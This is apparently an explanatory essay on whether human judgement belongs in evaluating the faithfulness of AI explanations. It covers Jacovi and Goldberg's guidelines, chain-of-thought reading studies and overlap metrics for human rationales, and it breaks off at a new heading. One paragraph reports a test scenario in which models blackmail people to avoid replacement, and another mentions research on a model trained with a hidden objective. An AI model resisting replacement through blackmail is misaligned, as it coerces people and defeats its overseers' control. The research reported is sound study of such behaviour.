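# Whether human judgement should be kept out of faithfulness evaluation of AI explanations

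## Faithful and convincing explanations, and the rule against human judgement

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why an AI model gave a particular output. Most current models are neural networks, which compute their outputs using millions or billions of learned numbers. Nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from those numbers, so researchers have built methods that produce an explanation alongside the output, such as a heat map over the words of a medical record or a paragraph of reasons. Doctors, judges and engineers may act on these explanations, so the explanations need to describe the model accurately. This is hard to check because an explanation can convince its readers and still misdescribe what the model did.

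In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about models that process human language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued against testing whether an explanation is true to the model by asking people how good it is, because human judgement measures only how convincing the explanation is. Researchers still cite this guideline, the exclusion rule for short, when they leave people out of their experiments.

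### Four kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu, where the explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as counting towards the prediction and "no fatigue" as counting against it. The paper's method, LIME, deletes random parts of the input and records the model's output for each altered version. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting versions closer to the original more heavily, and uses the weights in that sum as the scores.

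A highlight marks some input words as the ones that mattered. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes a model that checks a claim against a passage of evidence. The claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, and a highlight might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA".

Free-text explanations give reasons in ordinary sentences and can include facts that are not in the input. For the same claim, one might say, "The riots were in Los Angeles County, which has more residents than any other." Some systems generate the explanation after the answer, some generate it first and derive the answer from it, and some generate the two together.

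A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. For example, a model checking a claim against evidence might write that the riots happened in Los Angeles, that Los Angeles County is the largest by population, and that the evidence therefore supports the claim. Researchers introduced the technique mainly because it made models more accurate. People also read the steps as an account of how the model got to its answer, and this second use is the one that matters for faithfulness evaluation.

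### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. Most recent work uses these two terms, but the literature also contains "fidelity", "descriptive accuracy" and "trustworthiness" for roughly the first, and "persuasiveness" for the second.

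One classifier is enough to show that an explanation can be faithful without being convincing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME then gave high scores to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These are absurd reasons for calling a text atheist, but they fit the training data. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was therefore unconvincing but apparently faithful. If another method had highlighted "God" and "scripture" for the same classifier, most readers would have accepted the explanation and gone on trusting a model that had learned to recognise message headers.

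The second half of that case is invented, but one paper measured a similar result. *Attention weights* are numbers that some neural networks compute for each input word, and people often read them as importance scores. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) collected about 700 crowd-worker comparisons between trained and untrained attention weights. The workers preferred the trained weights in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained ones in 18.0%, and the rest were draws. They found the trained weights sensible 93.3% of the time. But a search guided by the trained weights needed about 17 probes to find the word that most influenced the model, which was worse than the random baseline.

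LIME's own objective already kept a separate term for accuracy about the model. For an input $x$ and a model $f$, the method looks for the simple stand-in model $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures faithfulness, as how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on inputs near $x$, with $\pi_x$ setting what counts as near. $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is, which is a rough proxy for how hard it is for a human reader to understand. Reducing $\Omega$ can increase $\mathcal{L}$, since a shorter explanation usually leaves out more of what the model does.

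Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will therefore be wrong on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead when an explanation is faithful enough to use. Sun points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on assumptions. Sun also distinguishes a third property, utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal such as making a better decision.

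### How researchers evaluated explanations before the rule

In the mid-2010s the field had few settled methods. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that evaluation rested largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted approaches to evaluation into three kinds.

In *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do their real task with the help of the model's explanations. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and researchers measure the quality of the diagnoses, ideally comparing how much the model's explanations help with how much human-written ones do. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or state what would have to change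 for the model to answer differently. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people and scores explanations on a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features they use.

People were the standard throughout this scheme. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", and they thought proxies were most appropriate when experiments with people had already validated them. The proxies they had in mind mostly tracked simplicity. Later writers described the third kind, functionally-grounded evaluation, differently. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, describes it as a check on how well the explanation reflects the model. By then, faithfulness was being treated as a separate property to measure without people.

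Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, discussed proposed European rules on a right to explanation and asked how anyone could prove an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing". Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, gave this worry its influential form by dividing explanations into descriptive and persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the underlying model as closely as its format permits. If the format is a decision tree of limited depth, for example, the descriptive explanation is the tree of that depth that best reproduces the model's outputs. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that match to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or patience. The term is less critical than it sounds, because it covers simplifying an explanation so that people can follow it.

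Herman warned about researchers scoring explanations by how people react to them. Users understand and trust a model better when it fits their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation eventually scores higher by matching them, even as it describes the model less accurately. In Herman's account, publication makes this worse because journals and conferences favour the methods with the best scores, and other researchers copy those methods. A whole line of work can then become fitted to human bias without anyone intending it.

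Herman did not propose to get rid of human evaluation. One suggestion was to split the work in two: first build the most accurate explanation the format allows and test it with automatic measures, then adapt it for readers, for instance by cutting a decision tree 40 levels deep down to 10. People would matter only for the second step. The other suggestion was to write the user's bias into the objective, as a term of the form

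$$C_{user} \sum_i \left( y_{user}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{expl}(x_i) \right)^2$$

where $y_{user}$ is what the user expects for an input, $\hat{y}_{expl}$ is what the explanation predicts, and $C_{user}$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. The pull towards the user's expectations would then at least be visible, and researchers could turn it up or down.

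Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) passed the warning on to a wider audience in their survey *Explaining Explanations*, writing that relying on human evaluation can lead researchers to build persuasive systems rather than transparent ones. They added that it is unethical to simplify a system's description to win trust if users cannot understand the limits of the simplification.

The words "plausible" and "faithful" became prominent in a dispute over attention weights. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace had argued that attention is not explanation, because they could often find very different weights that left the model's prediction nearly unchanged. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that it depends on the kind of explanation one wants. The existence of alternatives should worry someone who wants the one faithful explanation, but not someone who wants a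 plausible one, which they said people must evaluate. For the faithful kind, they devised tests without human subjects. In one, they trained a second model to copy the first model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the first's. Jacovi and Goldberg later made it a rule to use human judgement to evaluate plausibility but not faithfulness.

### The five guidelines

Jacovi and Goldberg took the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility from Herman and from Wiegreffe and Pinter. They complained that most papers did not specify which property they were testing, and that some conflated the two. To illustrate the danger, they imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction of *recidivism* (whether a defendant will offend again) and an explanation of it. The judge believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and the decision that follows has legal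 force. A plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" here, because a less convincing one might have made the judge suspicious.

They then set out five guidelines for evaluating faithfulness. In plain words:

1. Say which property you are evaluating, faithfulness or plausibility, and use a method that suits it.
2. Do not use human judgement of how good an explanation is.
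3. Do not use gold labels, meaning answers that people have supplied and that the evaluation treats as correct.
4. Do not take a model's "inherent interpretability" on trust. If its designers say that it explains itself, test its explanations as strictly as any others.
5. Where a system helps people with a task, do not treat their performance on the task as evidence of faithfulness.

The second guideline is the exclusion rule. It rests mainly on the claim that people who do not already understand the model cannot tell whether an explanation of it is faithful. The rule can be read in two ways. Its heading bars human judgement "on the quality of interpretation", which on a narrow reading means only that researchers should not ask people how good an explanation is. The text below the heading ends with the broader statement that human judgement should stay out of faithfulness evaluation, which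 on a broad reading excludes any human task. Both readings exclude rating scales, but only the broad one excludes experiments in which people use an explanation without having to grade it.

### The rule in 2026

Six years on, some researchers still follow the rule when designing experiments. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three language models to score better on one measure of faithfulness and checked whether their scores on other measures also rose. All six measures were automatic. Under the heading "Lack of User Study", they argue that a human evaluation would assume people can judge whether a chain of thought reflects the model's internal process, which people cannot do when the model has billions of parameters. They write that such an evaluation "may be methodologically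 flawed" and cite Jacovi and Goldberg in support.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, make the same case in nearly the same words in an appendix headed "Infeasibility of Human Evaluation". This is hardly independent confirmation, since the earlier paper's five authors all signed this one too. But the rule also has support outside that group. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, tested reports in which a language model explains a dementia forecast for patients who lack some of the usual tests. If a report stated that a missing brain scan would change the forecast, Kamalov restored the scan data and checked whether the forecast changed. Citing Jacovi and Goldberg, Kamalov defined the measures by the model's behaviour and its attribution scores, and used human annotation to validate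 the software that split the reports into separate claims.

Researchers still use people to evaluate explanations. Sun, for example, reports human ratings of free-text explanations alongside automatic faithfulness tests, and treats the ratings as evidence about quality and helpfulness to readers, largely in line with the first guideline.

### Where people enter an evaluation

"Human judgement" covers a good many activities, and a case against one of them need not carry over to the next. A person can take part in an evaluation as any of the following:

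- A rater, who says how good or how convincing an explanation is.
- A source of correct answers, who supplies gold labels or marks the words that justify the right answer (a human rationale), so that researchers can compare the model's explanation with them.
- A user, who works on a task with the explanation at hand while researchers measure the results.
- A test designer, who decides what an automatic test will delete or alter in the input, and which change in the output will count as a sign of faithfulness.
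- A predictor, who uses the explanation to work out what the model will do. How well this goes is the explanation's simulatability, and some researchers now give the predictor's job to a language model.
- A reader, who settles what an explanation claims about the model before anyone can test the claim.
- An expert annotator, who labels single chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. The instructions for *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of such labels, ask annotators to read the question, the reasoning and the answer, to mark the reasoning 0 for unfaithful, 1 for faithful or 2 for uncertain, and to describe briefly what is wrong with any chain they mark 0.

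## The argument that people cannot judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg make their case against human ratings in only a few lines. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and the process by which a model reached its output.
2. People who need an explanation do not understand that process. If they did, the explanation would be unnecessary.
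3. So people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful.
4. When researchers ask them anyway, their verdicts record how plausible they find the explanation.
5. Human judgement should therefore stay out of faithfulness evaluation.

If faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and the model it explains, people cannot judge it from the explanation alone. For example, two models might sort film reviews into positive and negative, one relying on adjectives and the other on the number of exclamation marks. Both might come with the same heat-map, which highlights the word "dreadful". A rater who sees only the heat-maps has no basis for scoring them differently, although only the first model's heat-map is faithful. Better raters would not help, because the two cases differ only in the models.

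*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on systems that describe a model's internal activity in words, gives a general form of this requirement. A check must be able to refute the explanation and must rest on something the explanation cannot influence. The paper mentions explanation methods whose output stays the same after researchers randomise the model's weights. Such output gives no information about the model, and nobody could discover this by looking at the output alone.

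The remark that anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation is weaker, because it depends on the evaluator and the audience being the same person. A researcher who has built a model to follow a known rule does not need an explanation of it, and is therefore well placed to grade explanations meant for other people.

The remark also treats understanding as all or nothing. Partial understanding can expose some false explanations, though it will rarely confirm a true one. Suppose a hospital engineer knows only that a diagnostic model never receives the patient's age. The engineer can reject an explanation that gives age as the main reason, but has little basis for judging one that gives blood pressure, which the model receives but may not use.

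Knowing medicine doesn't tell a rater how a model reasons. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a doctor may spot flawed reasoning in an explanation that a layperson finds convincing, and they want studies of plausibility to take raters' expertise into account. In a test of faithfulness, though, the doctor's expertise could make the ratings less accurate, because a faithful explanation of a model that reasons badly will show the bad reasoning, and the doctor will mark it down.

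*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on how explanations help people who decide with an AI's advice, gives an example of the same difficulty. A model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan, and the explanation highlights a mark outside the lung. This should alarm a radiologist, but the radiologist cannot tell from the highlighted scan whether the model relied on the mark or whether the explanation misreports how the model reached a sound diagnosis.

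### What readers can tell from a chain of thought

Goldberg later helped test whether readers know what a model did. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed people chains of thought and asked which earlier sentence had influenced a later one. They consider being able to identify that sentence necessary for understanding the text as the model uses it.

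The chains came from two publicly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which had solved 15 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths questions. To build an answer key, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the target sentence again. Let $C$ be the chain before the target and $N(C)$ the sentence that the model writes next. The target depends on an earlier sentence $e$ exactly when $N(C)$ differs in meaning from $N(C \setminus e)$, where $C \setminus e$ is the same chain without $e$. The model always chose its most probable next word, so random variation could not cause a difference. Another language model scored how close the two sentences were in meaning on a ten-point scale. A score of 2 or less meant the deleted sentence was an influence, a score of 8 or more meant it was not, and the researchers set aside the cases in between.

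Each of the 50 questions listed four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target sentence. As a hint, participants also saw how the target sentence would begin if that one were missing. All 80 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke English as their first language, and those with better scores earned a bonus.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Those with a background in science or engineering did no better than the others, and neither did those who took longer over a question. Pooling everyone's answers helped a little, with the most popular choice being right on 40% of the questions.

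Participants scored much higher on chains from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on chains from Qwen-3 (20.9%). The Qwen-3 score is below chance, which suggests that something in those chains drew people towards the wrong sentences. But there were only about 25 questions for each model, so a few unusual questions could account for part of the gap.

These results support the claim that readers do not know how a model produced its output. The participants did not rate the chains for faithfulness, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about such ratings. But if people cannot tell which sentences the model used, they are unlikely to judge accurately how well the chain represents the model's reasoning.

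Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, cite the experiment and suggest why reading fails. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and the text so far is all it carries from one step to the next. They compare the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard in each interval. That person would write whatever helped with the next interval, perhaps in a private shorthand, and a visitor could easily misread the board.

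They also give an arithmetical example. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each one can be computed from those before it. A program could instead write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 if it subtracted 10 whenever it read a number and added 10 whenever it wrote one. The program would still compute the sequence correctly, but anyone who took the written numbers for the Catalan numbers would be misled. The example shows that text can drive a computation without having its ordinary meaning, but how often language models use text in this way is an empirical question that it cannot answer.

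### Whether an influence is a reason

The 29% figure depends on counting a sentence as an influence whenever removing it changes the target sentence. Readers may use a different standard when they look for a reason.

One question in the study by Levy and colleagues was about a man buying 16 glasses, every second one at a discount. The model calculated a total of 64 dollars and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants picked the sentence that calculated the discounted price. The answer key listed the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see", because without it the model went straight to stating the total. The opening affected what the model wrote later, but few people would call it the model's reason for doubting the sum.

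In another question, the target sentence multiplied Seattle's 20 sheep by 4 to get the number in Charleston. Participants most often chose the statement that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which is a premise of that calculation. Their answer counted as wrong, presumably because the model repeated the fact later in the chain, so deleting one copy made no difference.

A sentence can change while the quantity being calculated stays the same. In a question about a dance class, removing one sentence changed another from "16 divided by 4 is 4" to one that began calculating 25% of 16 by multiplying by 0.25. The answer key still counted this as a change of content.

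Always taking the most probable word also distorts the measurement of influence. If the model gives two continuations almost equal probability, a deletion that lowers the original one from 51% to 49% changes the output and counts as an influence. A deletion that lowers it from 95% to 60% has a far larger effect on the model but does not count, because the output stays the same.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue more generally that a single chain of thought is too little evidence for claims about causes. They sample many continuations from the same point and compare their outcomes. A deleted idea often reappears a few sentences later, so they keep intervening until it stays away before measuring how its absence affects the outcome.

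Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a measure closer to the everyday idea of a reason, namely the effect of a step on the final answer. For a chain so far $s$ and a next step $a$, they define the step's advantage as

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the probability that the model ends with its original answer when it continues from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same probability once it has added $a$. They estimate these probabilities by sampling 50 continuations at each step. In one geometry problem, the model wrote at one point that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that it might have made one in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important. The earlier one had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the later one raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

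Du and colleagues found that fewer chains had any step that made an appreciable difference on easy problem sets such as GSM8K. They mostly tested smaller models than Levy and colleagues did, but the finding suggests that many influences in the earlier answer key had no effect on the answer.

Reading also works poorly on this measure, at least when language models do it. Du and colleagues asked several models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. On problems from the same sets as the training data, the best model without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allows. Training for the task helped a good deal with chains that ended in a wrong answer, but the trained models still reached only 10–20% of the maximum on chains that ended in a right answer.

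Sentences that sound like motives can be especially misleading. Macar and colleagues studied a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail when they face replacement. The models' chains of thought contain declarations such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When the researchers removed such sentences and kept the idea from coming back, the model's final choice hardly changed, even though a reader would naturally take them as the reason for the blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

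An effect on the final answer does not cover everything people mean by a reason either. Du and colleagues describe a model that evaluates a logical expression and would get it right from any point in the chain. A step that works out part of the expression then has an advantage of zero, although the answer logically depends on it. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which sentences steer a chain of thought, similarly distinguishes sentences that start a line of computation from sentences that do necessary work whose result is already settled. A reader could reasonably call either kind a reason.

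Levy and colleagues established that people cannot foresee how deleting one sentence will change another. Their evidence that people misunderstand why the model gave its answer is weaker, though the later experiments make it likely that people would do badly at this too.

### Checking by experiment

The 80 participants failed because they had only the text and no access to the models. Someone with access could have deleted each of the four sentences in turn, rerun the model and scored close to 100%, because that is how the researchers made the answer key.

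People can often check what they could not have produced. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of a maze, where someone who cannot find the way out can still check whether a drawn path crosses a wall. The paper connects this with research on group decisions, where members who cannot solve a problem may still know enough to recognise a correct solution. People cannot see a model's process the way they can see a maze, so to check an explanation of a model they need other evidence about what it does, which experiments can supply.

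Several researchers have built tools for this. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants edited documents and immediately saw how the model's prediction and explanation changed. One task was to edit a text to reduce the model's confidence in its answer. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) describes a similar tool for images. The user guesses what a classifier is sensitive to, changes that feature of the picture, and sees whether the classifier's decision changes as expected. These are checks in the sense of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, since the guess can turn out wrong and the result depends on the model.

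People may not learn much from such a tool. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), ten participants used an editor to test their guesses about a model that classified heartbeats. When the model reacted in ways they had not expected, they relied on it less. This was appropriate because the model was less accurate for those types of heartbeat, but the participants gained little insight into its reasoning.

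The participants also tended not to use the editor when the similar examples on the screen agreed with one another, because they felt no need to check. Plausibility can therefore still affect an evaluation that seems to exclude it, because if people test only the explanations they doubt, the ones they find convincing go untested. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the tests in advance and running them on every explanation.

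In a more ambitious exercise, the AI company Anthropic (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three of the teams found it, using methods that included probing the model's behaviour and examining its internal workings. The teams did not understand the model when they started, but they reached conclusions that the people who had trained it could check.

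People who do not already understand the model therefore cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful, but they may be able to tell if they can run suitable experiments.

### From unreliable opinions to a ban on human judgement

Even if raters see only the explanation, their verdicts may still be worth something, because people's reactions can track things they don't understand. Most people can smell that milk has gone off without knowing any chemistry. Ratings might likewise track faithfulness for reasons nobody has worked out. The evidence is discouraging, though, because ratings have failed to track how much an explanation helps people predict the model.

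So there is a fair case against asking people about "the quality of interpretation". On the narrow reading, the exclusion rule forbids only this. The broad reading relies on the guideline's closing words, "human judgement should not be involved in evaluation for faithfulness".

The argument supports the broad version only if people's sense of what is convincing affects the result whatever they do in an evaluation. For some tasks this is plainly false. If a research assistant deletes a word the researchers have specified and records the model's new output, the result will be the same whether or not the assistant finds the explanation convincing. If a participant predicts what the model will do, the researchers mark the prediction against the model's actual output, so a convincing but false explanation can lower the participant's score. For other tasks the premise is partly true. A researcher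 who decides what to delete relies on assumptions about what might matter, but does not decide how the model responds.

Jacovi and Goldberg's paper points towards the narrow reading. Their survey of existing measures includes one in which people see the input and the explanation and try to predict the model's decision. They list it as a way to measure how well an explanation matches the model when the explanation cannot make decisions itself. They report other researchers' methods without endorsing the assumptions behind them, but they do not object to this method's use of people. Their conclusion calls for evaluation free from the influence of an explanation's "convincing power", and it is possible to remove that influence without excluding people.

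Later writers have interpreted the same passage differently. Some cite it to justify not running a user study. Kamalov takes it to mean that researchers can evaluate faithfulness, unlike plausibility, without human judgement, but not that they must. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* presents it as an argument that testing faithfulness requires an experiment, such as randomising the weights, and that checking whether a reader finds the explanation plausible is not enough.

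The same paper shows how a test without people can go wrong. In the systems it discusses, one component turns a model's internal activity into text and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that text. A successful reconstruction suggests that the text contains information about the model. But the reconstruction could also succeed if the two components ended up using a code that no human reader would understand, so someone has to read the text to find out whether it explains anything.

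### When a false explanation helps its users

Jacovi and Goldberg support their fifth guideline, on users' performance, with an imagined system that produces a heat-map over the words of a text. The heat-map marks random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Neither pattern is related to how the model reached its answer.

Suppose a task has two possible answers and the model is right on 70 of 100 cases. Its heat-maps mark punctuation in the 30 cases it gets wrong and in no others. A user who always accepts the model's answer gets 70 right. Another user finds it absurd that a comma should decide the answer, and switches to the other answer whenever the heat-map marks punctuation. This user gets all 100 right, even though every heat-map is false.

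The explanations helped by signalling that the model had made a mistake. A warning light that came on with each wrong answer would have helped just as much, even though it would clearly not be an account of the model's reasoning.

Real explanations would give a weaker signal. Let $a$ be the share of cases the model gets right, $p$ the share of its right answers that come with a convincing explanation, and $q$ the same share for its wrong answers. A user who accepts the answer when the explanation is convincing and switches when it is not will be right in a share of cases equal to

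$$a\,p + (1-a)(1-q)$$

The imagined system has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. With $a = 0.7$, $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, the user gets 78 cases out of 100 right, which is still better than 70. If $p$ falls to 0.8 and $q$ rises to 0.6, the user gets 68 right.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore overstate their point when they write that any correlation between plausibility and the model's accuracy will improve users' performance. In the last case, convincing explanations go with right answers more often than with wrong ones, but the user would have done better to ignore the explanations and accept every answer, because the model is right in 14 of the 26 cases with an unconvincing explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning still holds, because when performance does rise, the whole gain can come from a correlation between plausibility and accuracy.

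Performance can also fail to improve when an explanation is faithful. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of a large linear model's weights, which describe the model accurately but are far too numerous for anyone to use to check a decision. In another of its examples, a model wrongly labels a film review as positive. The explanation highlights words praising the special effects, though the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The model may well have relied on those words, but a reader who sees only them will accept the wrong answer.

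Measuring how well people perform with an explanation is at least different from asking their opinion of it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave people a model's reasoning in six formats. Participants preferred formats that laid out a plan or split the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step text was better for checking the reasoning. With the preferred formats, people more often reported errors in reasoning that was correct. A researcher who asked only which format people liked would have recommended the wrong one. However, the study measured how well the formats helped readers and was not designed to show whether any of them described the model accurately.

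An obvious reply to Jacovi and Goldberg is that helping people is a good aim. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the field to judge its work partly by the decisions and improvements it makes possible. They would use studies with people to test whether explanations improve decisions. To test faithfulness, they propose changing the parts of the model that an explanation identifies and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. So even strong advocates of usefulness measure it separately from faithfulness, in line with the guideline.

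Researchers disagree more about whether a useful explanation has to be faithful. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation helps the person check the answer. People often reach an answer quickly and work out a justification afterwards, and the justification can still help someone else verify the answer. By contrast, Herrewijnen and colleagues maintain that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that usefulness complements faithfulness but cannot replace it.

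Who is right depends on what the person is going to do. Someone who follows a drawn path through a maze can check it against the walls, however the computer found it. An engineer who wants to repair a model has to rely on what the explanation implies about the model. The engineer in charge of the imagined system would naturally conclude from its heat-maps that the model's errors come from its attention to punctuation. The engineer could then strip out every comma and full stop and would have no reason to expect fewer errors, even though the user had scored perfectly with the same heat-maps.

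## Comparing explanations with human reasons and correct answers

Researchers can compare an explanation with a human rationale, such as the words that annotators marked to justify calling a film review negative, instead of asking people for their opinion of the explanation. The annotators never see the explanation, so its persuasiveness cannot influence them. However, Jacovi and Goldberg's third guideline is still an objection to this method. It rules out gold labels because they introduce people's ideas of what the model *should* do, and a human rationale contains those ideas in even more detail.

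### Scoring the overlap

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven collections of texts with human rationales and proposed scores that many later papers use. Let $H$ be the set of words the annotators marked and $E$ the set the explanation highlights. If a method gives every word a score, researchers keep the highest-scoring words as $E$. They then compute

$$P = \frac{|H \cap E|}{|E|}, \qquad R = \frac{|H \cap E|}{|H|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

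Precision, $P$, is the share of the explanation's words that the annotators also marked. Recall, $R$, is the share of the words marked by the annotators that the explanation includes. $F_1$ is high only when both are high, and it counts as 0 when the explanation and the annotators' selection have no words in common. In a looser version, two phrases match when the words they share make up more than half of the words that occur in either.

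$F_1$ also depends on how much the annotators mark. If they mark 10 words of a 20-word review, an explanation that picks 10 words at random will score 0.5 on average. If they mark 2 words, a random pick of 2 will average 0.1. For this reason Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

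$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which the two sides agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. When language models highlighted their own reasons for classifying English film reviews, the kappa between their highlights and people's was mostly 0.4 to 0.6.

Annotators also disagree with one another. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) describes annotation as an objective standard for uncontentious tasks, such as finding an object in a picture. For hate speech, which is more contentious, *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of only 0.49 on the marked words in one English collection, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In one post about immigration, only one of three annotators marked the word "idiot". An explanation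 containing that word scores higher if researchers keep every word that anyone marked, and lower if they keep only those that a majority marked.

### The director's name

Better annotation would not solve the main problem. In a made-up example, a classifier labels the review "Marlow's latest is dull and slow" negative with a probability of 0.9. It has learned from its training data that films by the director Marlow get bad reviews, and it does not use the adjectives. The annotators mark "dull" and "slow".

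| Words the explanation highlights | Precision | Recall | F1 | Probability of "negative" after deleting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| dull, slow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Marlow, dull, slow | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Deleting the director's name reverses the classifier's answer, but deleting the adjectives doesn't change it. The explanation that names the director is therefore faithful, yet it scores 0 while the false explanation gets full marks. Adding two irrelevant words to the faithful explanation raises its score to 0.8.

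The formulas for precision and recall contain only $H$ and $E$. $H$ stays the same whichever classifier researchers study, so the classifier affects the score only through the explanation, whose accuracy is in question. The score therefore measures whether the explanation agrees with people about the review. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement does not establish that the model relied on the words, and they measure faithfulness separately with deletion tests.

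Real classifiers use names in this way. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple classifier to sentences from film reviews. It learns one weight per word, so the weights show which words it relies on. "Spielberg" counted strongly towards a positive label, and the surname of the action star Steven Seagal counted more heavily towards a negative one than "failure" did. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) found a similar pattern in a neural network, whose representation of "Spielberg" was close to those of words of praise.

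Different models can also respond differently to the same human rationale. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, gave language models only the words that people had marked. In general, BERT became less confident of the right answer, while ModernBERT, which is of similar size, became more confident. Some of this difference may come from how the two models handle broken sentences. But the result suggests that BERT relies more on the unmarked words, and if so, the human rationale cannot describe both models equally well.

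The explanation method that agrees best with people is sometimes not the most faithful. On the film reviews in *ERASER*, attention weights matched the human rationales better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, on a measure of how well a method ranks the words people marked above the rest). Yet deleting the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more, by 0.187 against 0.129 for attention. LIME scored better on both measures in some of the other collections, so agreement with people and faithfulness do not always conflict. Sun reports a similar trade-off for one of three types of highlight.

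Adding the scores together can hide such conflicts. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) calculates each method's overall performance score by adding two overlap scores and the fall in confidence when the highlighted words are deleted, then subtracting the fall when only those words remain. Suppose the Marlow classifier gives a probability of 0.9 when it sees only "Marlow" and 0.3 when it sees only "dull" and "slow". The faithful explanation then scores 0 + 0 + 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, and the false one scores 1 + 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 1.4.

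### When the model is wrong

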